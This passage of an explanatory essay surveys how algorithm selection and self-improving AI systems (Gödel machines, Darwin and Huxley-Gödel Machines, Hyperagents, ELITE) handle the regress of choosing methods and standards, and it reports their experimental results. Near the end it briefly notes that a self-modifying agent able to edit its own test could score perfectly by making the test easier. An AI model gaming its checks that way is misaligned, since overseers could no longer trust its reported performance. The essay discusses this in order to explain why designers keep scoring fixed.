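The objection is that the owner does not have the table and must estimate the gain from the fourth level before doing the work. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the fourth level would save 4 hours and an 80% chance that it would save 0.25. The expected saving is $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 1$ hour, which is less than the 1.5 hours the work would take, so the owner should stop. But a quick test that revealed which case is true would allow the owner to go on only if the saving would be 4 hours. The test would be worth $0.2 \times (4 - 1.5) = 0.5$ hours, so the owner should run it if it takes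 less than half an hour. That calculation relies on the 20% estimate, which the owner could also spend time improving.

How much this matters depends on how the gains change from level to level. In the table they shrink steadily, so stopping one level too early or too late loses only half an hour, and rough estimates are good enough. But if a higher level might reveal that the owner's whole approach was wrong, a bad estimate could lead to a large loss. Thorstad expects the effort required to rise rapidly from level to level and the benefits soon to diminish, which would favour stopping early. Experiments would be needed to show whether selection among learning algorithms follows this pattern.

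### Lipman's limit result

Lipman proves that the regress does not make the idea of an optimal way of deciding inconsistent, but does not say when to stop.

In one of Lipman's examples, a person can take $100 or a second payment, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The person knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so the second payment is uncertain to them. They could also try to compute the answer, or first buy a book of algorithms. These options bring new uncertainty, such as how long a computation will take, and there may be ways to reduce that uncertainty too.

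For any set of options $O$, let $U(O)$ be the person's uncertainty about those options, and let $D(U(O))$ be the options available once every way of reducing that uncertainty is included. The regress ends if there is a set for which

$$O = D(U(O)).$$

This is a *fixed point*: adding every way of thinking harder about the options in the set produces no option that it lacks.

The construction generally keeps growing even after all the finite levels. A person could plan to do a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on. This plan belongs to no finite level, so it is a new option even when every finite level is available. Lipman therefore continues the construction using the transfinite numbers of set theory, and proves that it eventually stops growing. The proof needs a limit on how much uncertainty one computation can resolve. Without this limit, there would always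 be more ways of deciding than the description of the person's uncertainty could cover. With stricter limits, which would suit a real computer with a deadline, the finite levels are enough.

At the fixed point, the person's options already include every available way of thinking further. It is therefore consistent to assume that the person takes whichever option seems best, including stopping thinking. Only the economist building the model works through the levels, not the person being modelled.

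Lipman acknowledges that the result shows that a suitable set of options exists without showing how to construct it, and that it takes the person's perceptions as given, though they may be badly wrong. No way of deciding can remove all uncertainty about itself. Thorstad adds that the higher levels are less and less relevant to the problems people with limited abilities face. The result defends economists' models against a charge of inconsistency, but the builder of a selector cannot use it to decide whether another hour of search is worthwhile.

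### Bounded optimality

Type II rationality applies to an agent deciding whether to think or act. *Bounded optimality*, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed in the 1990s, applies to the whole program that the agent runs. Hüllermeier and colleagues give a definition that amounts to

$$P^{*} \in \underset{P \text{ runs on } M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim E}\left[\,U(P, M, e)\,\right].$$

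$M$ is a machine, and the candidates are all the programs $P$ that can run on it. $E$ is the distribution of situations the program may face, and $e$ is one of those situations. $U(P, M, e)$ measures how well the program does in $e$ when $M$ runs it, and $P^{*}$ is a program with the highest average $U$ over $E$. The definition needs no separate penalty for computation time, because a program that computes for too long on $M$ will act too late and score badly.

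Suppose a laptop has one hour to produce a spam filter. One program always returns logistic regression with standard settings. Another compares three learners by cross-validation. A third spends ten minutes predicting which search method will work best and the remaining fifty searching. Bounded optimality ranks these programs by the average quality of the filters they produce on the datasets the laptop is likely to face. It requires no separate justification for the ten minutes the third program spends choosing a search method, or for the first program spending none.

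This ends the regress inside the program but leaves it to the designer. Finding $P^{*}$ is a search over every program the machine can run, and the designer has to decide how to search and when to stop. A program could take over some of this work by rewriting itself, as in the proposed Gödel machine. Both approaches still need a source for the measure $U$.

Existing AutoML systems make some decisions of this kind. ML-Plan, for example, decides when to switch from looking for new candidates to re-examining the best ones it has found. But Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that no existing system manages its own search in a provably optimal way.

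### Selecting among selectors

Two experiments have tested what happens when software adds another level. Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier ran the first in *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020). They compare the idea to building a house, where most people pick a general contractor, who then picks the craftsmen. Tornede, Gehring and colleagues extended the work in *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021).

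Both used collections of problems, such as finding out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, from the ASlib library. The researchers took seven existing algorithm selectors and trained the same seven methods to predict which selector would make the best choice on a given problem. They scored the selectors by average runtime, with a penalty for failing to finish, and rescaled the scores so that 0 matches an *oracle* that always picks the best algorithm for each problem and 1 matches always using the single algorithm that is best on average.

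Adding a level of selection can rule out the best algorithm for a problem. Suppose there are two algorithms and two selectors, and both selectors pick the first algorithm on a problem where the second is faster. An oracle choosing between the algorithms would pick the second, but an oracle choosing between the selectors could only get the first. The resulting loss ranged from under 1% to over 85%, depending on the collection of problems, though it was usually below 10%. A selector of selectors also has to beat the best single selector, which already adapts to each problem and is therefore a stronger baseline than the best single algorithm, which an ordinary selector has to beat. This left less room for improvement, but still enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

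The extra level outperformed every ordinary selector in only 3 of the 25 collections in the 2020 experiment and 4 of the 13 in the 2021 experiment. It did make performance somewhat more consistent across collections.

A simpler use of the same seven selectors worked much better. Tornede and colleagues had all of them rank the algorithms, then combined the rankings with a fixed voting rule, such as the Borda count, which gives an algorithm more points the higher it stands in each ranking. Voting improved the median score by more than 40% over the previous state of the art, without any learning at the upper level. Running seven selectors instead of one added very little time. Tornede and colleagues suggest that the features of a problem, such as the length of a formula, contain too little information to show which selector to trust, while the selectors' predictions contain more.

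These experiments tested algorithms for logical and combinatorial problems, and learning algorithms may behave differently. But the results count against a simple version of the stopping argument, in which each level is worth less than the one below. The same level was worth little when a program had to learn which votes to trust, and a good deal when it only counted them. Someone who had tried only the first method and seen no gain might have stopped too early.

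### What Auto-sklearn 2.0 gained from choosing its own policy

Auto-sklearn 2.0 adds a level to the selection of learners by choosing among eight search policies, which combine four ways of validating candidates with two ways of dividing up the time. One way of dividing the time gives every candidate a full training run. The other, *successive halving*, gives many candidates a short run, keeps the best, and gives those a longer one. The researchers ran the system on 208 datasets and trained it to predict which policy would do best, based on the number of examples and the number of features in a dataset.

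Feurer and colleagues tested the system on 39 other datasets. The table shows the average rescaled error after 10 and 60 minutes of search, where lower is better. "PoSH" is the intermediate version, which had the improved list of starting candidates but a policy its designers picked by hand.

| System | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-sklearn 1.0 | 16.21 | 7.17 |
| PoSH Auto-sklearn (policy picked by hand) | 4.11 | 3.19 |
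| One learned policy for all datasets | 3.69 | 2.44 |
| Auto-sklearn 2.0 (a policy for each dataset) | 3.58 | 2.47 |
| Random policy for each run | 8.32 | 6.18 |
| Best policy in hindsight | 2.33 | 1.22 |

The largest improvement came before the system chose any policy for itself. Part of that improvement came from a few large datasets on which version 1.0 ran out of time or memory. Learning one policy from data, instead of picking it by hand, brought a further gain. Choosing a separate policy for each dataset added almost nothing, since it was slightly but not statistically significantly better at 10 minutes and slightly worse on average at 60.

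A simple hand-written rule helped more. If a dataset is larger than anything in the training collection, the system discards its prediction and uses the policy that needs the least compute. Without this rule, the error of Auto-sklearn 2.0 rose from 3.58 to 4.79 at 10 minutes and from 2.47 to 5.43 at 60 minutes. Limiting the choice of policies also helped a little. With only the four policies that run every candidate in full, the errors were 3.50 and 2.39, even though the best result possible in hindsight was worse.

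The last row of the table shows why it is hard to say whether the designers should have stopped a level earlier. A perfect choice of policy would have cut the error by about a third at 10 minutes and by half at 60, but the system could not achieve this gain with the information it had. Feurer and colleagues expect that more datasets and better methods will eventually make the extra flexibility worthwhile. An estimate of a level's value therefore has to include both the gain from a perfect choice and how much of that gain the available method can achieve.

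### The regress that ends at a person

In a much less technical version of the view, people choose algorithms to solve practical problems, and they try a few, soon find one that works well enough, and stop. There may be several layers of software, but the chain of choices soon reaches a person. Nobody designed that person to choose algorithms, and people have no formal model of how they recognise that something is good enough. On this argument, there is no infinite regress.

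This view is largely right as a description, even of automated systems. Auto-sklearn 2.0 selects its own policy, but a person decided whether to let it run for ten minutes or an hour.

However, the fact that people do stop does not answer Lin's question, which was what makes it rational to stop. People sometimes stop too soon. Thorstad discusses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Thorstad points out that accepting quick answers may still be a sensible policy, because checking them all would take a lot of effort. A person can therefore have good judgement about when to stop and still stop at the wrong point on a particular problem. To defend that judgement, one would have to look at how well it works over many problems, which is how Feurer and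 colleagues assessed search policies.

The argument also leaves open whether a program could judge as well as a person does. A program with a target and a time limit stops too, but a person chooses the target and limit.

### Good enough by what standard?

Every technical way of stopping the regress relies on a measure that somebody has already supplied. Good's calculation needs gains and costs in the same unit. In Lipman's model, the person has a utility function from the start, and bounded optimality takes $U$ as given. Satisficing seems to need less, since it requires only a threshold, but the threshold can decide the result. In the email run, the satisficer chose nearest neighbour with a threshold of 11%. It would have chosen the decision tree at 12.5% and logistic regression at 10%.

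A program could adjust the target, making it stricter when the first candidate passes easily and looser when every candidate fails. It would then usually find something to accept. But how hard a target is to meet has nothing to do with how much harm a lost email does.

The appeal to a person has the same gap. Suppose a company's email administrator decides that an error of 10% is good enough, and the filter then deletes a message that an employee badly needed. The employee can ask why 10% was acceptable. Saying that the administrator was satisfied identifies who set the standard but doesn't show that it was a good one. The administrator may have reasons, such as the price of a better filter, but giving them restarts the regress of standards.

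Sometimes a judgement that a system is good enough needs no further justification. If people choose filters for their own mail and only they are harmed by the mistakes, nobody else has grounds to complain when they are satisfied. But when a hospital chooses a diagnostic system, missed illnesses harm its patients. The hospital's staff may have excellent judgement about when to stop comparing systems, but they would still owe the patients a reason for the number of missed illnesses they were prepared to accept.

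## The view that a self-modifying system can close the regress

On this view, nobody has to decide at which level the regress of methods should stop, because one program can work on every level. A program that can rewrite itself, including the part that makes the improvements, does not need another program above it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hyperagents* that adding another level "merely shifts the issue upward", and that the solution is a system that can analyse, modify and evaluate itself.

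### The Gödel machine

The purest version of the idea is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with two programs: a *problem solver*, which deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, and a *proof searcher*, which looks for rewrites and for proofs that they would help.

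Before the machine starts, its designer gives it a *utility function*. A typical one is

$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\,\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, including its software, and $Env$ is the state of its surroundings. The reward at time $\tau$ is $r(\tau)$, and the sum runs from the present, $t$, to the end of the machine's life, $T$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}$ is the average under $\mu$, a probability distribution for how the surroundings respond. The machine could have earned more reward in the time it spends on a long proof, so the function penalizes deliberation, much as Good's Type II rationality does.

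The designer also writes axioms that specify how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what software the machine starts with, which inputs count as reward, how the environment might behave, and how to reason about probabilities.

The proof searcher then runs many small programs that build proofs from these axioms by standard rules of inference. They also write candidate rewrites. The aim is to prove a statement of one particular form, the *target theorem*:

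$$u\left[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 1),\, Env(t_1)\right] \;>\; u\left[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switchbit} = 0),\, Env(t_1)\right]$$

The switchbit is a single bit of memory, and $\oplus$ means "the same state, except that". The candidate takes control if the bit is 1 at time $t_1$, and the present software keeps running if it is 0. Once the searcher has proved the theorem, the machine sets the bit to 1, and the candidate may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

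Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and receives 1 unit of reward an hour, but loses two hours of reward whenever it installs a rewrite. The searcher has found a rewrite that would raise the reward to 1.5 units an hour. If the search continues, in ten hours it will find one that would raise the reward to 2 units an hour.

| Choice | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Install the rewrite and stop searching | 98 × 1.5 | 147 |
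| Leave the software as it is | 10 × 1 + 88 × 2 | 186 |
| Install the rewrite and keep searching | 10 × 1.5 + 86 × 2 | 187 |

If the axioms are strong enough to prove these totals, the machine will reject a version of the rewrite that deletes the proof searcher and accept one that keeps it.

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* covers the general case. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. This follows because leaving the software as it is means continuing to search, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already accounts for every alternative the searcher might find later. The left-hand side likewise accounts for every further change the new software would make. Proving that a rewrite is good therefore also proves that it is good for later rewrites, and for the rewrites those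 lead to. Schmidhuber concludes that all the meta-levels collapse into one.

### What the theorem takes for granted

"Globally optimal" here means only that a rewrite is better than waiting, given the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will find the best possible program, or that it will ever rewrite anything.

Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time will miss many proofs that exist. Schmidhuber replies that if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, people cannot do much about it either. But people often adopt improvements without proof because they worked in trials, whereas a Gödel machine may adopt one only if it can derive the benefit from its axioms.

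The initial proof searcher matters too. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each small program $w$ a probability $P(w)$, with shorter programs more likely, and divides its time in proportion. If $w$ can find a proof in $f$ steps, the searcher needs on the order of $f / P(w)$ steps. In a language with 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions has a probability of about $10^{-34}$. Even if that program needed only one step to find a proof, a computer running a billion billion steps a second would take about 300 million years to reach it. The machine could later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to find that first rewrite with the initial searcher.

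The axioms also contain the expectations about the world that Wolpert's theorem shows a learner needs, so these too come from the designer.

A Gödel machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. Suppose it runs a spam filter, and its utility function penalizes all mistakes equally. Someone proposes a new function that treats losing a real email as ten times as bad as letting spam through. Under the new function, the filter would deliver an email with an 80% chance of being spam, which raises the expected number of mistakes from 0.2 to 0.8. This is worse according to the old function, so the machine would reject the change, however good the reasons for it.

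### Fitness monotonic execution

A program can also change itself without proving anything. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, use neural networks that adjust their own weights. Normally a learning algorithm designed by people, such as backpropagation, does this. In their networks, each layer computes

$$y, k, q, \beta = W\psi(x), \qquad W \leftarrow W + \sigma(\beta)\,\bigl(\psi(W\psi(q)) - \psi(W\psi(k))\bigr) \otimes \psi(k).$$

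$W$ is the layer's matrix of weights, $x$ is its input and $y$ is its ordinary output. The additional outputs $k$, $q$ and $\beta$ determine which weights change and by how much. The functions $\psi$ and $\sigma$ keep numbers within a fixed range, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of another, so that a few outputs can change a whole matrix. Because $k$, $q$ and $\beta$ depend on $W$, each change to the weights also affects the next change.

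Most self-changes will be useless, so something has to favour the good ones. *Fitness monotonic execution* starts with a pool of one network with random weights. It picks a network from the pool, with a higher chance for networks that have earned more reward per step. The network runs on the task for 1,000 steps, changing its own weights as it goes. The changed version then joins the pool, and the procedure repeats. The procedure only gives more running time to networks that do well, and never specifies how a network should change.

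Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried this on very small tasks. One was a two-armed bandit, a game with two levers, where one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the procedure had found a network that always chose the lever with the reward. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. In cart-pole, a task that involves moving a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that the procedure selects for good ways of self-modifying as well as for good play. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but hill climbing is a weak baseline.

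In a third experiment, the rewarded lever changed at random intervals. Only networks that received their reward as an input learned to follow the changes. Even a network that controls all its own weights needs an outside signal that specifies what counts as success.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber call it an open question whether their procedure is itself a "(minimalistic) meta optimizer". There is a good case that it is, because the rule that allocates running time according to reward acts as a selector, and no network can alter that rule. People also chose the architecture and the length of each run.

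### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply self-rewriting to coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. They argue that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to such a system would help. A tool for running tests sounds useful, for example, but its effect depends on the model's training and the task. A better theorem prover would not solve this, because nobody has axioms that describe how a new tool will change a language model's behavior. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore tests each change instead of proving that it helps.

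The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at a coding benchmark and proposes a new feature. It then writes the feature into a copy of its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. The system tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It keeps weak agents because they may lead to better ones, an idea borrowed from research on open-ended search.

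After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system developed more precise editing tools and learned to try a problem several times and pick the best attempt. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. When each agent replaced the last, with no archive, a bad change made later progress harder. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

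Zhang, Hu and colleagues rely on what they call a key assumption, that an agent that is better at the benchmark is also better at improving itself. This is plausible for coding agents, since self-improvement is a coding task. But improving an agent also requires working out what is wrong with it, while the benchmark consists of problems that somebody has already described.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

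Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption and found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. They propose judging an agent by its *clade*, a term the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's *clade metaproductivity* is

$$\mathrm{CMP}_{\pi}(\mathcal{T}, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_{\pi}(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\left[\,\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B,\, a)} U(a')\right].$$

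$\mathcal{T}$ is the family tree of agents so far, and $\pi$ is the policy that guides the search. Suppose the search modifies agent $a$ next and then follows $\pi$ until its budget runs out, ending with the tree $\mathcal{T}_B$. $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that final tree, and $U(a')$ is the share of benchmark tasks that agent $a'$ solves. Clade metaproductivity is thus the expected score of the best agent in the clade when the search ends. (This form assumes that the search also picks its final agent by $U$.)

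Nobody can know this value in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tests taken by all agents in the clade}}$$

In the following case, two agents have each taken 20 tests and have two children that have done the same.

| | Own score | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
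|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 32 of 60 (53%) |
| Agent B | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 38 of 60 (63%) |

A search guided by each agent's own score would tend to build on A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B, whose changes have been improvements. It randomly draws a plausible pass rate for each clade and expands the agent with the highest draw. Between these two, it would select B about 87% of the time at the start of a run. The draws vary less as the budget runs down, so with half the budget left it would select B about 94% of the time.

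The estimate is an average, while the definition concerns the best agent in the clade, so a clade with one excellent agent and many bad ones would look worse than it is. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing high-scoring agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knew the true clade metaproductivity of every agent could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's score counts, that tests give the same results on average whenever they are run, that proofs use none of the budget, and that each self-modification uses one unit of it. The assumption about proofs departs greatly from the original machine, which had to weigh every hour of proof search against the reward it could have earned in that time.

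Wang and colleagues checked the estimate by comparing it with the best score among each agent's descendants. They left the branch containing the best descendant out of the estimate so that it could not include the score it was being compared with. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's guide and 0.44 for the guide used by the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), which edits its own code to improve its cost, speed and benchmark performance.

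All three systems started from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and the third system 30. A lead of two tasks is small, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, it raised the share solved from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks the search had never used, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

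People decided to switch from judging agents by their own scores to judging them by their clades, which was a choice between two selection methods. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have made that choice because its agents cannot edit the rule for picking parents, so the regress of methods remained open for these systems.

### Hyperagents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to let the system edit more of its own method. They point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine has another part that its agents cannot edit, a handwritten step that turns test results into instructions for the next change. They also argue that its key assumption fails outside coding, since getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at modifying its own code.

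A *hyperagent* is one editable program with two parts. The *task agent* does the task, and the *meta agent* modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. The rest of the system works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, with an archive and tests. The first meta agent is very simple and is told little more than to modify any part of the code.

The researchers ran the system on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, which a standard algorithm uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives median scores on held-out tests over five runs of 100 rounds, with 95% confidence intervals.

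| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
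| Existing handmade solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review is less impressive than it looks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that the initial agent scored 0 because its answers were not in the required format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers. Guessing would score far above 0 on a yes-or-no question, and one agent that accepted 99% of the papers was right 49% of the time. The handmade reviewer's 0.630 is a more useful comparison, and it lies inside the hyperagents' interval.

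The zeros in the other rows probably have the same cause. They suggest that a fixed meta agent usually failed to repair the format, which is a real failure but weak evidence about reviewing. Robot reward design gives clearer evidence. The system made some progress with a fixed meta agent, but its interval lies entirely below the full system's. The full system's reward functions usually made the robot jump, whereas the handmade function, which rewards height, made it stand as tall as it could.

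Hyperagents also did better than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. On this evidence, a self-modifying meta agent can replace adapting the system by hand, but it is unclear whether it does better.

To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and stopped them from changing further. In 50 rounds the transferred hyperagents raised the score by 0.630 (0.540–0.630), compared with 0.0 (0.0–0.130) for the initial one. Transferring only the meta agent raised it by almost as much, 0.620. These meta agents had written tools to record scores and notes on earlier attempts, which are useful for almost any task. But the grading score also started at 0 because of a format failure, so part of the gain again came from fixing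 the format.

The advantage did not clearly last. After the hyperagents had modified themselves for 200 rounds, those with transferred experience reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and those starting afresh reached 0.610 (0.510–0.680), a difference that was not significant. Learning how to improve gave the system an early advantage, but the results do not yet show the accelerating progress that self-improvement might bring.

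The researchers also let hyperagents rewrite the rule for picking parents, which was fixed in the main experiments. The hyperagents started with random choice and, in every run, soon devised a version of a well-known rule that balances high scores against little-tried options. The average score over the two tasks was 0.491 (0.387–0.512), compared with 0.428 (0.407–0.432) for random choice throughout and 0.532 (0.384–0.586) for the rule designed by hand. None of these differences was significant. The system can therefore take over parent selection too, but it has not yet outperformed the handwritten rule.

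### Self-improvement without benchmark scores

All these systems use a score to decide which changes to keep. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without one, called ELITE. A coding agent looks for weaknesses in its own code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one as a separate version of itself. Its language model then reads the seven versions, judges which ideas fit together and which are redundant, conflicting, incomplete or too complex, and writes one new agent that combines the compatible ones. Fixed checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools, but do not measure how well it solves problems.

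Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two earlier machines on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. The earlier machines used their results on these tasks to guide their search, but ELITE did not. The researchers then tested all the agents on tasks from two other benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The figures for the evolved agents are averages of three runs, except for the version that chose by score, which was run once.

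| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, keeping the version with the best score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE without the fixed checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE nearly matched the others on the tasks they had optimised for, and did better on the benchmarks that none of them had used. ELITE still relied on a standard from outside, so these results don't show that a self-improving system can do without one. The language model started with criteria for a good coding agent, the designers wrote the questions it had to answer about each idea, and neither the criteria nor the questions changed during the search. Without the fixed checks, ELITE's agents ended up worse than the one they started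 from.

ELITE also could not detect when it had misjudged an update. In one run, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates but fell after two of them. Only the researchers could see these drops, because they tested the agents afterwards.

### Which regress closes?

Each system can rewrite some of its parts and must take others as given.

| System | What it can rewrite | What stays fixed |
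|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including the proof searcher | The utility function, unless it approves its own replacement |
| Fitness monotonic execution | All the network's weights | The reward, the architecture, the rule that allots running time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the benchmark, parent selection, the step that writes instructions |
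| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the benchmark, the search policy with its clade estimate |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The language model, the tasks and their scoring, the number of rounds, parent selection (in the main experiments) |
| ELITE | The agent's code | The language model, the questions about each idea, the checks |

Self-reference can close the regress of methods. A Gödel machine needs no second machine to improve its proof searcher, because a proof about a rewrite already covers the rewrites that follow. The systems built so far close the regress only in part. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that every real system has a fixed boundary, and describe their own work as moving it outwards. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly separates what a system can change from the resources it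 depends on. It puts a Gödel machine's proof searcher and a Darwin Gödel Machine's archive in the first group, and the language model and the test results in the second.

Nothing in the table closes the regress of standards. Some researchers have taken steps toward bringing a system's criterion inside the boundary as well, which might seem to close it. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer along with its coding agents, although it still runs the full benchmark after the review. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues keep the scoring outside the boundary, partly to prevent agents from gaming it, since an agent that could edit its own test could score perfectly by making the test easier.

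Even if no agent cheats, a system that can change its criterion needs some way to judge the change. If it uses the old criterion, as the Gödel machine does, that criterion remains the final standard without ever being justified. If it uses the new one, almost any change will pass. For example, a spam filter optimized to make the fewest mistakes scores best when all mistakes count equally, and a filter optimized to give lost emails ten times the weight scores best under that weighting. These scores give no reason to prefer either criterion, because each filter is judged by the criterion it was optimized for. Replacing a proof searcher doesn't raise this problem, because two proof searchers can be compared by how much each contributes to the same utility function.

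## The view that search can do without an objective

All the self-modifying systems relied on a standard that somebody had set. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley question whether a search needs one. They argue that on ambitious problems, rewarding progress towards the goal often stops a search from reaching it, and that looking for anything new can work better. If a search needs no standard, there is no regress of standards.

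### Why an ambitious objective can mislead

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in, so a search that rewarded only outward movement would never find the way out. Lehman and Stanley call a problem *deceptive* when following the score leads to a dead end.

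Proponents of this view think most ambitious problems are deceptive because the steps that lead to a discovery rarely resemble it. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out that humans look little like their flatworm ancestors. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 130*), Stanley adds that the first computers used vacuum tubes, though nobody who wanted a computer would have thought to start there.

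Their interest in the idea came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users picked images they liked, the site produced variations, and other users could continue from any published result. People found pictures of skulls, cars and butterflies this way, usually starting from a picture that looked like something else. When researchers set such pictures as targets for the same algorithm, it could not effectively recreate them. Picbreeder's users still applied criteria, since each chose by personal taste, but they did not all share a single one.

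Stanley applies the argument to the search for learning algorithms in an interview with Gradient Flow. He argues that journals and conferences mostly expect a new algorithm to beat existing ones on a benchmark or to come with a proof, so ideas that do neither are lost, even if they could have led to something better. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their parents, which gives the argument some support. Stanley grants that pursuing an objective is sometimes rational.

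The claim that hard problems are deceptive is partly a matter of definition, because Stanley says a problem without deception would not be hard. But a problem can also be hard because each trial takes a lot of computation, and searching for novelty does not reduce the computation per trial.

### Novelty search

*Novelty search* is an evolutionary algorithm that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The experimenter first chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate does. The novelty of candidate $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

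$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $\text{dist}$ measures how much two behaviours differ. The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive* of candidates whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they appeared. The archive discourages the search from returning to old behaviours. The most novel candidates reproduce with random changes.

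Suppose robots are searching a maze for its exit at (0, 0), and the behaviour description is the position where a robot stops. Two earlier robots stopped at (0, 5) and (0, 9). One new robot stops at (0, 4) and another at (12, 0).

| New robot | Distance to exit | Distances to earlier robots | Novelty ($k = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at (0, 4) | 4 | 1 and 5 | 3 |
| Stops at (12, 0) | 12 | 13 and 15 | 14 |

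A search that rewards closeness to the exit ranks the first robot higher, while novelty search ranks the second higher. If a wall stands between (0, 4) and the exit, and the only way round it passes through (12, 0), the second robot is the better choice.

### The maze experiments

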